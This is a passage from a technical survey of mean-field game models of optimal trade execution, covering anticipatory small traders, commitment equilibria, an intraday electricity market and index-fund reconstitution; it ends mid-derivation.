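The small traders have the same objective as in the 2019 model of Huang and colleagues, including the penalty Γ·q(T)² at the close, but with an added penalty φ·∫q² dt on positions held during the day.

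In the partial Nash equilibrium, only the small traders optimise, taking the large trader's orders as given. In what Cheng and colleagues call an "overall Nash equilibrium", those orders must also be the large trader's best reply to the small traders' average path. The overall equilibrium is open-loop.

### The turn at each order

Suppose the next order is an instant away. A small trader who buys one more share now, rather than just after the order, avoids the price jump of λ0·ξ. The extra share costs 2a·v + b·m on top of the market price, including the higher cost of the other shares the trader is buying at that moment. In equilibrium the two moments must be equally attractive:

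2a·v(before) + b·m(before) = λ0·ξ + 2a·v(after) + b·m(after).

Averaging over the small traders puts m in place of v, so

m(before) − m(after) = λ0·ξ/(b + 2a).

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues set λ0 = 1, λ = 0.7, b = 0.1 and a = 0.05. The large trader's temporary cost a0 is 0.45, an impact of 0.4 plus a trading fee of 0.05. The average rate therefore drops by 5 for each unit ordered. If the small traders want the same position shortly before and after an order of one unit, they buy at a rate of about 2.5 until it arrives and then sell at about the same rate.

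Inventory aversion does not appear in this formula, so patient and impatient traders turn equally sharply. The formula does not contain a0 either, because it matters only in the instant when the large order pushes the price up by more than λ0·ξ. Small traders who trade at finite rates cannot sell a noticeable quantity in that instant, so they profit only from the part of the impact that lasts.

If all small traders have the same aversion, their average holding between orders satisfies

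(b + 2a)·E″ + λ·E′ − 2φ·E = 0.

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's trading desks follow the same equation, with 2a in place of b + 2a. Its solution between orders k and k + 1 is

E(t) = A_k·exp(θ1·t) + B_k·exp(θ2·t),

with the exponents

θ1, θ2 = [−λ ± √(λ² + 8φ·(b + 2a))] / (2·(b + 2a)).

At each order, the constants change so that E stays continuous and its slope drops by λ0·ξ/(b + 2a). The starting position and the closing condition (b + 2a)·m(T) + 2Γ·E(T) = 0 determine the remaining constants.

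The exponents are easiest to understand with a single order far from the open and the close. The small traders' position grows in proportion to exp(θ1·t) before the order and shrinks in proportion to exp(θ2·t) after it. With φ = 10, θ1 is 8.4 and θ2 is −11.9. If λ were zero, they would be 10 and −10. The small traders' own permanent impact makes them start buying earlier and get out faster, because each wants to buy and sell before the others. Without running aversion (φ = 0), θ1 is zero and θ2 is −3.5. The small traders then start buying at the open, however distant the order, and nothing makes them give up the position before the close.

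### Long and short round trips

The large trader buys one unit at each of nine dates, t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and the day ends at T = 1. Without small traders, it would pay 49 more in total than at the opening price. Cheng and colleagues plot the small traders' positions for different levels of aversion. The sizes given here follow from their formula.

Small traders who don't mind holding positions buy all day and keep everything. At the close their average position is about 95 units. Together they buy more than ten times as much as the large trader, and the large trader's cost rises from 49 to about 610. They can do this because they value their shares at a closing price that their own purchases have pushed up, and the model never makes them sell at that price. This result is better read as a sign of a problem with the traders' objective than as a forecast.

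When the small traders are averse to ending the day with a position (Γ = 2, φ = 0), their average position rises to 5.8 units by the fourth order, then falls to 0.5 by the close. This day-long round trip raises the large trader's cost by 48%.

With running aversion, the small traders also make a short round trip around each order, buying before it and selling after it. In the middle of the day at φ = 10, their average position is 0.54 when an order arrives and 0.48 halfway to the next one. The trips are therefore small, about 6% of the order's size, and come on top of a standing position of half a unit. As in Chen and colleagues' model, the steady price trend offsets the penalty on that position. At φ = 100 the position varies between about 0.03 and 0.09, so greater aversion removes most of the standing position but hardly shrinks the trips.

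Between two of the large trader's orders, the small traders therefore first sell and then buy. Cheng and colleagues compare this pattern with van Kervel and Menkveld's field study of institutional orders.

### Traders whose patience may run out

A trading firm may tolerate a position in the morning and come under pressure to cut it later. Cheng and colleagues let each small trader switch at random between levels of aversion, independently of the others. The coefficient on q² in a trader's value function now depends on the level i:

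ℓ2ᵢ′ + ℓ2ᵢ²/a − φᵢ + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ·ℓ2ⱼ = 0, with ℓ2ᵢ(T) = −Γᵢ.

For different levels i and j, Qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from i to j, and Qᵢᵢ is set so that row i sums to zero. A trader with no aversion now still has a negative ℓ2ᵢ if it may later switch to a level with aversion, so it limits its position in advance. Switching also changes the average holding at each level, even without trading, because traders keep their positions when they switch.

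In one experiment, half of the small traders start with no aversion and half with φ = 10 and Γ = 2. If no trader switches type, the indifferent half accumulate shares freely. If traders switch in both directions at rate 0.5, the two halves stay equal in size, but the small traders as a whole make round trips. An indifferent trader has a 39% chance of switching at least once during the day, which is enough to change its behavior from the start.

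Another experiment separates the two kinds of aversion. Traders at the first level dislike only holding a position at the close (Γ = 2), and traders at the second dislike only holding one during the day (φ = 10). The more quickly traders switch to the second level, the more clearly the crowd makes a round trip at each order.

### When small traders make the order cheaper

The small traders add λ·E(tk) + b·m(tk) to the price of order k. The first term is the lasting effect of the shares they have already bought. The second is negative if they are selling when the order fills, which lowers the price the large trader pays.

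Cheng and colleagues conclude that inventory-averse small traders lower the large trader's cost when their temporary impact is large relative to their permanent impact. They explain that, in this case, most of the effect of the small traders' early purchases has disappeared by the time the large trader's buy order arrives, while their later sales still help the large trader. *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar condition for a single strategic trader.

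In the middle of a long series of equal orders, one can work out roughly where the balance tips. Let d be the time between orders. The standing position is about λ0·ξ/(2φd), and it raises the price by λ times that amount. Just after an order the small traders sell at about half the jump, λ0·ξ/(2·(b + 2a)), which lowers the price by b times that amount. The discount is larger if

b/(b + 2a) > λ/(φ·d).

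The large trader's own impact λ0 cancels out. The left side is always below 1, so if φ·d is smaller than λ, the condition cannot hold, however large the temporary impact. Running aversion and the gap between orders therefore matter as much as the ratio that Cheng and colleagues emphasise. With φ = 10 and d = 0.1, b must exceed 0.23. Over the whole day the threshold drops to about 0.16, because the small traders hold less at the first and last orders.

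The graphs of this result use φ = 10 and Γ = 2 together. With Γ = 2 and no running aversion, the small traders raise the cost of the nine equal orders for every value of b, because they hold a large position for most of the day.

The discount also depends on the exact moment at which the order fills. In the model, the large trader pays the price that results from the small traders' rate just *after* the jump. They are buying until the order arrives, switch to selling at that instant, and the whole order benefits from the switch. Cheng and colleagues justify this by the small traders' quick reaction. If the order instead filled halfway through the jump, it would meet buying and selling in nearly equal amounts. The table shows how the small traders change the large trader's cost of 49 under both assumptions, again with φ = 10 and Γ = 2:

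| b | Order fills after the jump | Order fills halfway through the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.60 | +2.85 |
| 0.2 | −0.26 | +2.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 | +2.74 |

The savings in the middle column are about 1% of the total cost, and they disappear when the timing changes slightly. The small traders would probably also turn less sharply if they did not know the exact time of each order. Cheng and colleagues suggest uncertain execution times as an extension.

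*The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (Xu and Cheng, 2023), the source of the label "Round-Tripper", uses a different kind of model and gives some independent support for the idea that round trips can help the large trader. In this model, the large trader knows the asset's true value, and dealers set prices by inferring that value from the orders they receive. A single high-frequency trader gets a noisy signal of the large order and can trade before it and alongside it. If the high-frequency trader cares little about inventory, it trades in the same direction both times and always harms the large trader. If it is very averse to inventory, it reverses its trade when the large order arrives. If its aversion is intermediate, it makes the round trip only if its signal is inaccurate.

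Such a round trip benefits the large trader if the signal is rough or if many other fast orders arrive at random when the high-frequency trader takes its position. Those random orders make it harder for dealers to learn from the early trade, so it moves the price less. They play the same role as rapidly fading impact in the mean-field model. *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (2024) extends the analysis to several round-trippers. These traders harm the large trader when fast random orders are scarce, unless their signals are implausibly inaccurate, but help it when such orders are plentiful, even if they predict its order perfectly.

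Xu and Cheng suggest that regulators could restrict traders' positions during the day to steer them towards round trips. The condition derived above is consistent with this, since it is easier to satisfy when φ is higher. But the condition concerns running aversion, and a rule that only made traders finish the day flat could encourage the long round trip that costs the large trader most.

### How the large trader changes its orders

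So far the nine orders were equal. In the overall equilibrium the large trader adjusts them. Let zk = λ·E(tk) + b·m(tk) be the amount that the small traders add to the price at order k, and z̄ its average over the K orders. The large trader's best reply is

ξk = X/K − (zk − z̄)/(λ0 + 2a0).

The large trader buys less whenever the small traders make the price higher than its average over the day. With the numbers above, the denominator is 1.9. The small traders' path depends linearly on the large trader's orders, so Cheng and colleagues can calculate the small traders' response to each order separately and add the results. They then find the equilibrium by solving K − 1 linear equations.

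For φ = 0, their equations give the following orders:

| Date | Order if Γ = 0 | Order if Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.76 |

When the large trader buys early, as in the early schedule mentioned with the two-date example, the small traders have less to anticipate, and their final position falls from 95 units to 39. The large trader's cost falls from 610 to 278, still several times what it would pay if it traded alone. With Γ = 2, it follows the late schedule and buys half of its shares at the last two dates. This lowers its cost only slightly, from 72.8 with equal orders to 70.7, because small traders who foresee the delay also change their plans.

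Running aversion brings the large trader's schedule back towards equal orders. With φ = 10 and Γ = 2, the small traders add almost the same amount to the price at every date except the first and the last few. The large trader's best reply to the path they follow when its orders are equal is to place orders between 0.93 and 1.14. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anticipatory traders need not change how an institution splits its order. An institution that still trades in equal pieces may therefore have taken these traders into account.

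The open-loop equilibrium is somewhat at odds with the small traders' speed. The large trader assumes that they would not react if it changed its orders, even though they can react at any moment. Cont, Micheli and Neuman (2022), in *Fast and Slow Optimal Trading with Exogenous Information*, argue that a model with different speeds needs a commitment equilibrium for this reason. In their model, an institution trades continuously but fixes its whole plan using only the information available at the start. A single fast trader responds to that plan and to a signal about future prices that it observes throughout, and faces a steep penalty for holding a position at the end of each day.

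In their one-day example, the institution sells faster than it otherwise would at the start, before the fast trader's short sales have lowered the price. It sells more slowly in the middle and faster again at the end, when the fast trader is buying back. The orders for Γ = 2 in the table follow a similar pattern, dipping after the first order and rising towards the close.

When Cont and colleagues spread the sale over five days, the institution sells so much on the first day that the fast trader sells short alongside it, whatever the signal. On later days the institution sells less, and the fast trader may buy if there is a strong enough signal that the price will rise.

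## A large trader who commits to a plan first

In the two-date market, a large trader who committed to a plan could use simple algebra to work out the small traders' response and substitute it into its own cost. In continuous time, the plan and the response are both paths over a whole day, so the large trader needs to know how the plan at each moment affects the response at every moment.

### One more equation

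Suppose a seller has X shares, the small traders start with none, and everybody must end the day without a position. As in the model of Chen and colleagues, the small traders' average holding E responds to the seller's rate v0 according to

2a·E″ + λ·E′ − 2φ·E + λ0·v0 = 0, with E(0) = E(T) = 0.

Apart from the fixed amount λ0·X²/2, the seller's cost is

a0·∫v0² dt + φ0·∫Q0² dt + λ·∫v0·E dt.

The last term is the cost of the small traders' price impact. A seller who takes E as given chooses a rate that satisfies

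2a0·v0′ = 2φ0·Q0 − λ·E′.

A seller who commits also allows for the dependence of E on v0. One more share sold at noon changes the small traders' holdings all day, even in the morning, because they know the sale is coming. Let λ0·ψ(t) be the effect of trading one more share at time t on the seller's cost through all these changes. The best plan then solves

2a0·v0′ = 2φ0·Q0 − λ·E′ − λ0·ψ′,

2a·ψ″ − λ·ψ′ − 2φ·ψ + λ·v0 = 0, with ψ(0) = ψ(T) = 0.

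The equation for ψ is the small traders' own equation run backwards in time, with λ in place of λ0 in the last term. E(t) adds up the effects of sales at all times on the holdings at time t, while ψ(t) adds up the effects of a sale at time t on the holdings at all times. Since ψ starts at zero and then moves away from it, a seller who could start afresh at midday would choose a different plan. Lü and colleagues proved this time-inconsistency for a simpler game.

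If the seller doesn't mind holding shares during the day (φ0 = 0), the solution is simple: ψ(t) equals (λ/λ0)·E(T − t), and the committed seller trades at the rate

v0(t) = c − λ·[E(t) + E(T − t)]/(2a0),

where the constant c makes the sales add up to X. Without commitment, the term E(T − t) is missing. The committed plan is therefore symmetric, with the same selling rate an hour before the close as an hour after the open.

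This example uses the coefficients from Nakamura's experiments (λ0 = λ = 2, a0 = 1, a = 0.1, X = T = 1), but without any penalty on holdings during the day. A lone seller would sell at a constant rate. When small traders are present, the seller sells at 1.41 times that rate at the open and close if it takes their path as given, and at 1.75 times if it commits first. The small traders have no position at the open or the close, so they profit least from sales made then. They raise the seller's cost from 2.00 to 2.78 without commitment and to 2.75 with it. Commitment therefore saves the seller about 1%, about as little as in the two-date market.

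Fu and Horst (2018), in *Mean-Field Leader-Follower Games with Terminal State Constraint*, solve a model in which trading costs can vary unpredictably during the day and the follower may have private information about its own costs. Their follower is a single trader, and they obtain a mean-field game with a large trader as a variant. The leader in effect controls its own holding, the follower's holding and the follower's adjoint variable, which is the value to the follower of one more share. One of the leader's own adjoint variables has the same role as ψ and is again zero at both ends of the day.

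As in the timetable model, the deadline leaves a share's value at the close unknown. Fu and Horst therefore begin with traders who may keep some shares at a penalty. They let the penalty grow and prove that averages of the resulting plans converge to a plan that sells everything.

### Followers who know more than the leader

*Finite population games of optimal execution* (Evangelista and Thamsten, 2020) studies a leader who faces N high-frequency traders, the followers, who see everything the leader sees and possibly more. The price drifts at the rate λ0·v0 + λ·m̂, where m̂ is the leader's best estimate of the followers' average trading rate m. Nobody faces a hard deadline, but leftover shares are penalized, with penalty Γ0 for the leader and Γ for each follower.

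For each plan of the leader, the followers settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves. Their average holding and average rate solve the forward-backward system

dE = m dt,

2a·dm = (2φ·E − λ0·v0 − λ·m̂) dt + (λ/N)·dÊ + dM,

with 2a·m(T) = −2Γ·E(T) + (λ/N)·Ê(T). Here Ê is the leader's estimate of E, and M collects unpredictable news. The first equation runs forwards from the known starting position and the second backwards from the close. Without news, they reduce to the earlier equation for E with corrections of order 1/N, which appear because each follower allows for its own impact on the price. The leader's own equation contains an extra term that does the same work as λ0·ψ.

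The followers have a unique response to every plan if their temporary impact is large enough. One of these two conditions must hold:

- φ > 0 and 2a > λ²·(1 + 1/N)²/(4φ), or
- 2a > λ·(1 + 1/N)·T/√2.

Let θ be the amount by which 2a exceeds the smaller of the two right-hand sides. Evangelista and Thamsten define θ with the larger one, which makes it zero or negative whenever only one condition holds, but their proof works with the smaller. The leader has a unique best plan if 2Γ0 > λ0 and either 2a0 > λ0·λ·T²/θ or both φ0 > 0 and 2a0 > λ0²·λ²·T²/(2θ²·φ0). The requirement on Γ0 stops the leader from buying shares just to value them at a closing price raised by its own purchases. Evangelista and Thamsten also assume that the traders' payoffs are strictly concave.

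These conditions are much stricter than necessary. With Nakamura's coefficients and a large crowd, the followers' second condition would allow a trading day of only 0.14 instead of 1. But if the paths are not random, a closing penalty Γ of at least λ·(1 + 1/N)/4 is enough by itself to give the followers a unique response, and Nakamura's penalty is about twenty times that.

The followers also gain nothing from their informational advantage in this model. News about the price averages zero for every trader, and no other part of a trader's payoff depends on anything the followers could learn early. The leader's best plan and the average response the leader expects from the followers are therefore fixed from the start. The advantage would matter only if the followers had a signal about future prices, like the one Cont and colleagues give their single fast trader.

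Evangelista and Thamsten ask whether, when all traders have the same information, their equilibrium converges to that of Huang and colleagues as the number of followers grows. In general it should not, because the large trader in the 2019 model cannot commit to a plan in advance, and adding followers does not remove that difference.

*Optimal Execution Against Strategic Traders* (2025), a Princeton thesis, applies the mean-field version to a distressed institution that must liquidate within a fixed time. It derives explicit strategies for linear price impact and tests numerically how they depend on the parameters.

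### A large electricity producer

The most fully worked-out commitment model concerns electricity. Producers sell power for a particular hour a day ahead, then trade in an intraday market as their forecasts of wind and demand change. They pay a penalty if their position at delivery doesn't match the latest forecast. Féron, Tankov and Tinsi (2020) model this market with one large producer and many small ones in *Price formation and optimal trading in intraday electricity markets with a major player*. The large producer moves first. The small producers observe the large producer's forecast as well as their own forecasts, which the large producer cannot see.

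In Féron and colleagues' model, the market price is a fundamental price plus λ0 times the large producer's position plus λ times the small producers' average position. They obtain an explicit solution from three linked linear equations, one for each of these positions and one for a variable like ψ. They call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, but they solve only the commitment version. Setting the third variable to zero would give the open-loop version, so the two versions would be easy to compare.

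The solution is especially simple if the small producers can trade at no cost. They then react to the announced plan at once, so the price immediately reflects the large producer's expected final position and the timing of its trades no longer matters. The large producer buys every unit at nearly the final price, whereas a lone buyer pays on average only half of its own permanent impact. With a penalty of 100 and λ = 0.5, as in the simulations, the small producers would almost double the large producer's cost from permanent impact.

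For a finite market, Féron and colleagues adapt the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium so that if the large producer deviates, the small producers may respond optimally to its new plan. With N small producers, no producer gains more than C/√N by deviating, for some constant C. Unlike the guarantee of Chen and colleagues, this one requires no limit on the large producer's trading speed, because the proof shows that very fast trading costs more than it could bring in.

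In the simulations, 100 small producers trade over the last hours before delivery. Féron and colleagues used German wind data for January 2015 to estimate the size of the forecast changes, and chose plausible values for most other parameters. Early on, the small producers' average position tends to follow the large producer's, but later it moves away towards their own target.

They also find that prices are more volatile when the large producer has a larger share of the total price impact, and suggest that competition leaves traders fewer profit opportunities and so makes them less active. However, positions in this model change smoothly, so over very short intervals the price is exactly as volatile as the fundamental price, whoever is in the market. The estimated differences come from how far positions move between observations, and would shrink with more frequent observations. The simulations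 compare markets with and without a large producer, so they do not isolate the effect of the producer's commitment to a plan.

### Would an institution announce its plan?

In the model of Chen and colleagues, announcing the best plan in advance cannot cost the large trader more than the Nash equilibrium does. The small traders in the Nash equilibrium already foresee the large trader's schedule, so they would respond exactly as before if it announced that same schedule. Chen and colleagues' objection to commitment equilibria, that small traders can exploit a public plan, is therefore weak within their own model. An institution gains from keeping its plan secret only if secrecy keeps the others from knowing about its order, and both kinds of equilibrium assume that they know.

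In *Optimal hedging of an informed broker facing many traders*, Bergault, Cardaliaguet and Yan (2025) defend using a commitment equilibrium. They argue that other traders can infer an institution's execution pattern even if the institution never publishes it, and that announcing a sale can attract liquidity.

The first argument answers Chen and colleagues' point about secrecy, but it does not show that the institution is bound to its plan. A trader can still depart from a pattern that others have inferred. It may hesitate to do so if it expects to trade with the same firms again tomorrow, and a broker working to a client's timetable has less freedom to change course. An index fund is bound more tightly, because it trades according to public rules.

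Bergault and colleagues rely on Schoeneborn and Schied's *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (2007) for the second argument. In that paper's model, the seller must finish quickly, while competitors who know of the sale can keep trading afterwards. The competitors either sell alongside the seller or buy from it and resell later, depending on the market's liquidity, how many competitors there are and how much longer they can trade. The seller benefits from announcing the sale when temporary price impact outweighs permanent price impact.

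A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the seller sells X shares evenly over a time T1, and its temporary impact b lowers the price for everybody while it sells. A competitor who buys a share at time t pays λ0·X·t/T1 + b·X/T1 less than the initial price. After the sale, the temporary impact is gone and the share sells for λ0·X less than the initial price. The competitor therefore gains

b·X/T1 − λ0·X·(1 − t/T1).

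If b > λ0·T1, buying is profitable at every moment of the sale, and the competitors' purchases support the price the seller receives. If b is small, buying early loses money and selling short early is profitable. The condition b > λ0·T1 is easier to meet when T1 is short. This fits a result of Schoeneborn and Schied, cited in *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact*, that the seller benefits from a shorter deadline in some markets.

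According to *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation*, competitors who dislike risk may buy from the seller even without extra time, if all traders share a distant deadline. With no deadline, a trader without shares buys from the seller exactly when risk aversion times the variance of the price times temporary impact exceeds twice the square of permanent impact. A seller who dislikes risk sells faster, which increases its temporary impact.

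None of this can happen in the simple commitment model at the start of this section. Multiplying the small traders' equation by E and integrating over the day gives

λ·∫v0·E dt = (2λ/λ0)·∫[a·(E′)² + φ·E²] dt,

so small traders who start and end with no position raise the large trader's cost whatever plan it announces. Everybody there has the same deadline and pays only for its own haste. The model can therefore say how to announce a plan, but it offers no help in deciding whether to make the order public.

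Some large traders announce their orders. On Hyperliquid, an exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives, a trader can submit a large order whose direction, size and duration become public before it executes. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Barone and Lillo (2026) compared 465,000 such orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up without announcing them. They found that the announced orders moved the price by about 0.1 percentage points less during execution, with little or no sign of front-running.

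About nine in ten large orders in this sample were still hidden. The traders also chose what to announce, and those with valuable information had good reason to stay silent. An announcement may therefore have reassured others that the order was not based on bad news. The models above leave out this benefit because their large traders have no private information. Announcing an order also did not fully commit the trader to it, since some announced orders stopped before they were complete.

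### What an informed broker reveals

The large trader in the model of Bergault and colleagues is a broker who knows the drift of the price, meaning its average rate of change apart from anybody's trading. Many traders whose orders move the price do not know the drift. The broker commits to a strategy first, and that strategy determines what the others can learn. Bergault and colleagues find that the broker hides the drift until a critical time and then discloses it completely.

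The broker never releases the information gradually. Suppose that the drift stays the same all day and that the traders learn about it only from the broker. Let V(t) be the variance of their estimate at time t, as seen before the day begins. It is zero while they know nothing, can only increase, and reaches the full variance of the drift once they know everything. With linear trading rules and quadratic costs, the broker's expected profit depends on products of the traders' estimates at two times. The average of such a product equals V at the earlier time, because later corrections to the estimate are unpredictable. The expected profit is therefore linear in the curve V, so some curve that jumps once from zero to the full variance does at least as well as any gradual one.

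The best moment for the jump depends on the broker's position. Suppose the price is going to rise, and the broker buys shares in the first half of the day and sells them in the second. If the other traders learn of the rise too early, they push up the price while the broker is still buying, but if they learn of it late, they have little time to push up the price of the shares the broker already holds.

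In a simple case with weak price impact, no penalties on holdings and a day of length 1, the broker holds shares in proportion to t·(1 − t). The other traders cannot see its orders. If they learn the drift at time τ, their holdings afterwards are proportional to (t − τ)·(1 − t), and the broker's gain from their price impact is proportional to τ·(1 − τ)³. This gain is greatest at τ = 1/4, when the broker has bought three-quarters of its largest position. Disclosure at the open would bring no such gain, since the others would buy and sell at the same times as the broker. If they could see its orders, the broker would have to trade before τ as though it did not know the drift, and would give up some early profits.

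Commitment matters more here than it does for a selling schedule. A broker who holds shares at the time of disclosure wants the other traders to believe that the price will rise faster than it will, so they would ignore the announcement if the broker were free to exaggerate.

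## An index fund whose trades are announced

An index fund holds the stocks of a published index, such as the S&P 500, in the same proportions as the index. The fund has to buy stocks that join the index and sell those that leave. The index provider announces each change some days ahead, so anyone can work out roughly how many shares the fund will trade and when. The fund's trades move the price like any other large trader's, but it has almost no choice about them.

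*Strategic Index Reconstitution*, by Lukas-Benedikt Fiechtner and Jose Blanchet, models traders who exploit an index fund's announced trades. These *opportunists* buy stocks they expect to join the index, adjust their positions when the index provider announces the change, and then sell to the fund. They are the model's small traders, although they hold positions for days instead of seconds.

### Returns around index changes

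The index switches to its new members at a closing price, so a fund that trades at any other price may earn a different return from the index. Tasitsiomi (2025), in *On the hidden costs of passive investing*, cites an estimate that 56% of passive exchange-traded funds do much of their trading at the close on the day of the change. *Index-Tracking Rigidity and Arbitrage Opportunities in MSCI Index Reconstitutions* reports that when MSCI changes its indices, volume on the last day before the change exceeds ten times its normal level, and nearly half of the surge comes in the final minute.

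The opportunists can make or lose large sums. Fiechtner and Blanchet cite press reports that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium earned about $3.7 billion in June 2026, when several indices rebalanced, after losing about $900 million in early 2025.

Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, compared the returns of stocks added to the S&P 500 with those of the index itself. The average differences were:

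| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trading days before the announcement | 9.60% | 18.68% |
| 20 trading days before the announcement | 1.54% | 2.35% |
| Around the announcement | 4.94% | 1.02% |
| Around implementation | 3.55% | 0.26% |

The returns around the two events almost disappeared while the orders grew. In the early 1990s, S&P 500 funds bought hardly any of an added company's shares, and they now buy more than 6%.

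Greenwood and Sammon think that earlier buying by opportunists played only a limited part in shrinking the returns at the events. Such buying could also explain the larger returns over the 100 days before, but stocks that have risen a lot are more likely to enter the index anyway, and the committee that chooses them may have come to favor such stocks more. The return over the last 20 days, where anticipation should be clearest, has hardly changed. Greenwood and Sammon give more weight to the market having become better at supplying the shares. Most additions also now come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, and the funds that track that index sell the stock at the same time.

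Fiechtner and Blanchet also cite Pegoraro, Sammon and Shim (2026), who studied stocks that were added from outside S&P's family of indices between 2010 and 2024. Trading volume on implementation day was nearly 20% of these companies' shares, yet the average abnormal return was −0.09%.

### The fund's order and the opportunists' problem

The fund weights its stocks by the value of their publicly tradable shares. If stock j has f_j such shares and a price of s_j, the fund will hold κ·f_j shares of each new member, where

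κ = (value of the fund's present portfolio) / (sum of s_j·f_j over the new members).

Fiechtner and Blanchet calculate κ at fixed prices, so the opportunists cannot change the size of the order by moving the price. This keeps the opportunists' costs quadratic. They also replace the closing auction with trading spread evenly over the last day, which simplifies the proof that the game has a solution.

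For a single stock, let g be the fund's trading rate and m the opportunists' average rate. The price is an unpredictable fundamental value plus an impact I, which follows

dI = (−ρ·I + λ0·g + λ·m) dt.

When nobody trades, the impact halves every 0.69/ρ days.

Each opportunist also pays a temporary cost per share, equal to *a* times the sum of its own rate, the other opportunists' combined rate and the fund's rate. Buy and sell orders offset each other in this sum, as they would in an auction, so an opportunist who sells while the fund buys gets a better price.

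The model penalizes positions during the period and at the end. Leftover shares count at their fundamental value instead of the market price, so the opportunists cannot raise the value of their leftover shares by buying more, as the small traders in Cheng and colleagues' model can.

Each opportunist starts with its own probabilities for the possible new indices. It knows the average of everybody's probabilities but does not revise its own in response, and it learns nothing more until the announcement. Fiechtner and Blanchet think this describes the S&P 500, where a committee chooses the stocks, better than it does the Russell indices, whose published rules let traders update their forecasts as prices change.

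### Rules that hold from any position

Fiechtner and Blanchet first solve the game for a finite number N of opportunists. They look for a feedback equilibrium in which each opportunist's trading rate depends on its own holding, the average holding and the current price impact. If one opportunist buys more than expected, the others see the higher price and adjust. As in the two-date market, these trading rules must be best responses even in situations that never arise when everybody follows them.

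The solution works backwards. After an announcement the fund's order is certain, and an opportunist's expected cost is a quadratic function of three variables: the average holding, the difference between its own holding and that average, and the impact. Just before the announcement, its expected cost is the average of the costs after each possible announcement, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them.

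The fund's order appears only in the linear and constant terms of these functions. The quadratic terms follow a single Riccati equation for the whole period. With one stock, the unknown in that equation is a three-by-three matrix, however many opportunists there are.

To keep the solution of this equation finite, Fiechtner and Blanchet assume nobody can profit from their own price impact alone. The impact equation above guarantees this for one stock, but the assumption can fail with several. Suppose impact is permanent and buying a share of A raises the price of B by a dollar, while buying B has no effect on A. A trader could buy a share of B, buy a share of A, sell B for a dollar more and then sell A. Apart from temporary costs, which slow trading makes negligible, this round trip earns a dollar. The problem cannot arise if trades in each stock affect only that stock's price.

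The assumption limits how much the opportunists can earn. The fund's order does not enter the Riccati equation, so one can study the equation in a market without the fund. Any opportunist can stop trading and incur only the penalties on what it already holds, so its equilibrium cost cannot exceed those penalties. The cost also has a lower bound, because the opportunists as a group cannot earn money by moving the price and can gain only a limited amount from any price impact present at the start.

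Because the solution is bounded above and below, it never becomes infinite, and the equilibrium exists however long the trading period is. The feedback equilibrium of Micheli and colleagues, by comparison, required small price impact. The bounds depend on valuing leftover shares at their fundamental value. Fiechtner and Blanchet report that if these shares are valued at market prices instead, the solution can become infinite even when the other assumptions hold.

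### From many opportunists to infinitely many

For the mean-field limit, each opportunist again has a weight of λ/N in the impact equation. Let

ε_N = 1/N + (gap between the average beliefs of the N opportunists and of the limiting population).

Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that all trading rates, holdings and price impacts in the equilibrium with N opportunists differ from their mean-field values by at most a constant times ε_N. If the opportunists instead use their mean-field schedules in the finite market, none of them can gain more than a constant times ε_N² by deviating.

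The gain is proportional to the square of the error because costs are flat near the best choice, so a small error in the trading rate raises them very little. The two-date market with ten small traders followed the same pattern, where the error in the positions was of order 1/N and the possible gain was of order 1/N². If the opportunists' beliefs are random draws, their average typically differs from the population's by an amount of order 1/√N, and the possible gain is of order 1/N. This is still a faster rate than the 1/√N that Chen and colleagues proved for random inventories.

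Most earlier models with a large trader came only with a proof that mean-field strategies are nearly optimal in a finite market, whose true equilibrium could still look quite different. For example, in the two-date market with λ = 1.9 instead of 0.5 and the large trader's sales at date 1 fixed at 0.6, the small traders each sell 6 units in their equilibrium. If they all sell only 3, each earns 9.90 and could earn at most 9.92 by deviating. That gain is less than 0.3%, although everyone sells half as much as in equilibrium. A proof that the equilibrium itself converges rules out such a discrepancy.

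Neuman and Voß proved convergence for open-loop equilibria without a large trader. A feedback equilibrium adds another difference between the finite market and its limit, because each of the N opportunists expects the others to react to its trades, whereas in the limit nobody reacts to a single opportunist's trades. Fiechtner and Blanchet proved that the effect of these reactions disappears as N grows. An opportunist in a large market can therefore follow a schedule that depends only on the date, the announcement, its own beliefs and the average beliefs. It does not need to observe the others' holdings or know how many rivals it has.

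These results assume that all opportunists start without positions and that there is no initial price impact. They also apply only to the equilibrium that Fiechtner and Blanchet construct, so other equilibria might behave differently. Because the fund makes no choices, the theorem does not show convergence when the large trader also optimises.

### Five stocks competing for two places

In the numerical experiments, the index contains two of five stocks. It starts with Intel and Cisco, and the new index can be any of the ten possible pairs. The announcement comes after ten trading days, the fund trades on the twentieth day, and the opportunists have two more days to close their positions. The main experiment has 20 opportunists, and price impact has a half-life of half a day.

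The price changes in these experiments are far too large. If eBay replaces Cisco, the fund has to buy 17.6 million eBay shares, about 7% of those available. That fraction is realistic, but with the chosen coefficients the fund's purchases alone would raise the price from $53 to about $96 by the end of the day. The coefficients come from a study of order flow in which price impact is linear and permanent, and linear impact probably exaggerates the effect of such a large order. But a smaller order would reduce all positions and price changes in the same proportion, so the experiments can still show the direction of each effect.

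In the experiments, the price impact changes quickly at the start of trading and again after the announcement. It then stays almost level until the fund trades, even though the opportunists keep adjusting their positions. This is easiest to explain when there are infinitely many opportunists, negligible temporary costs and no penalties during the period. The expected price after the announcement must then be constant, because the opportunists would otherwise buy when it is low and sell when it is high.

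To raise the impact to I, traders must together buy I/λ0 shares at once, and to keep it there they must buy another ρ·I/λ0 shares a day. The opportunists finish with no shares, so over the D days from the announcement to the end, all these purchases must add up to the fund's order X. If we leave out trading before the announcement, this gives

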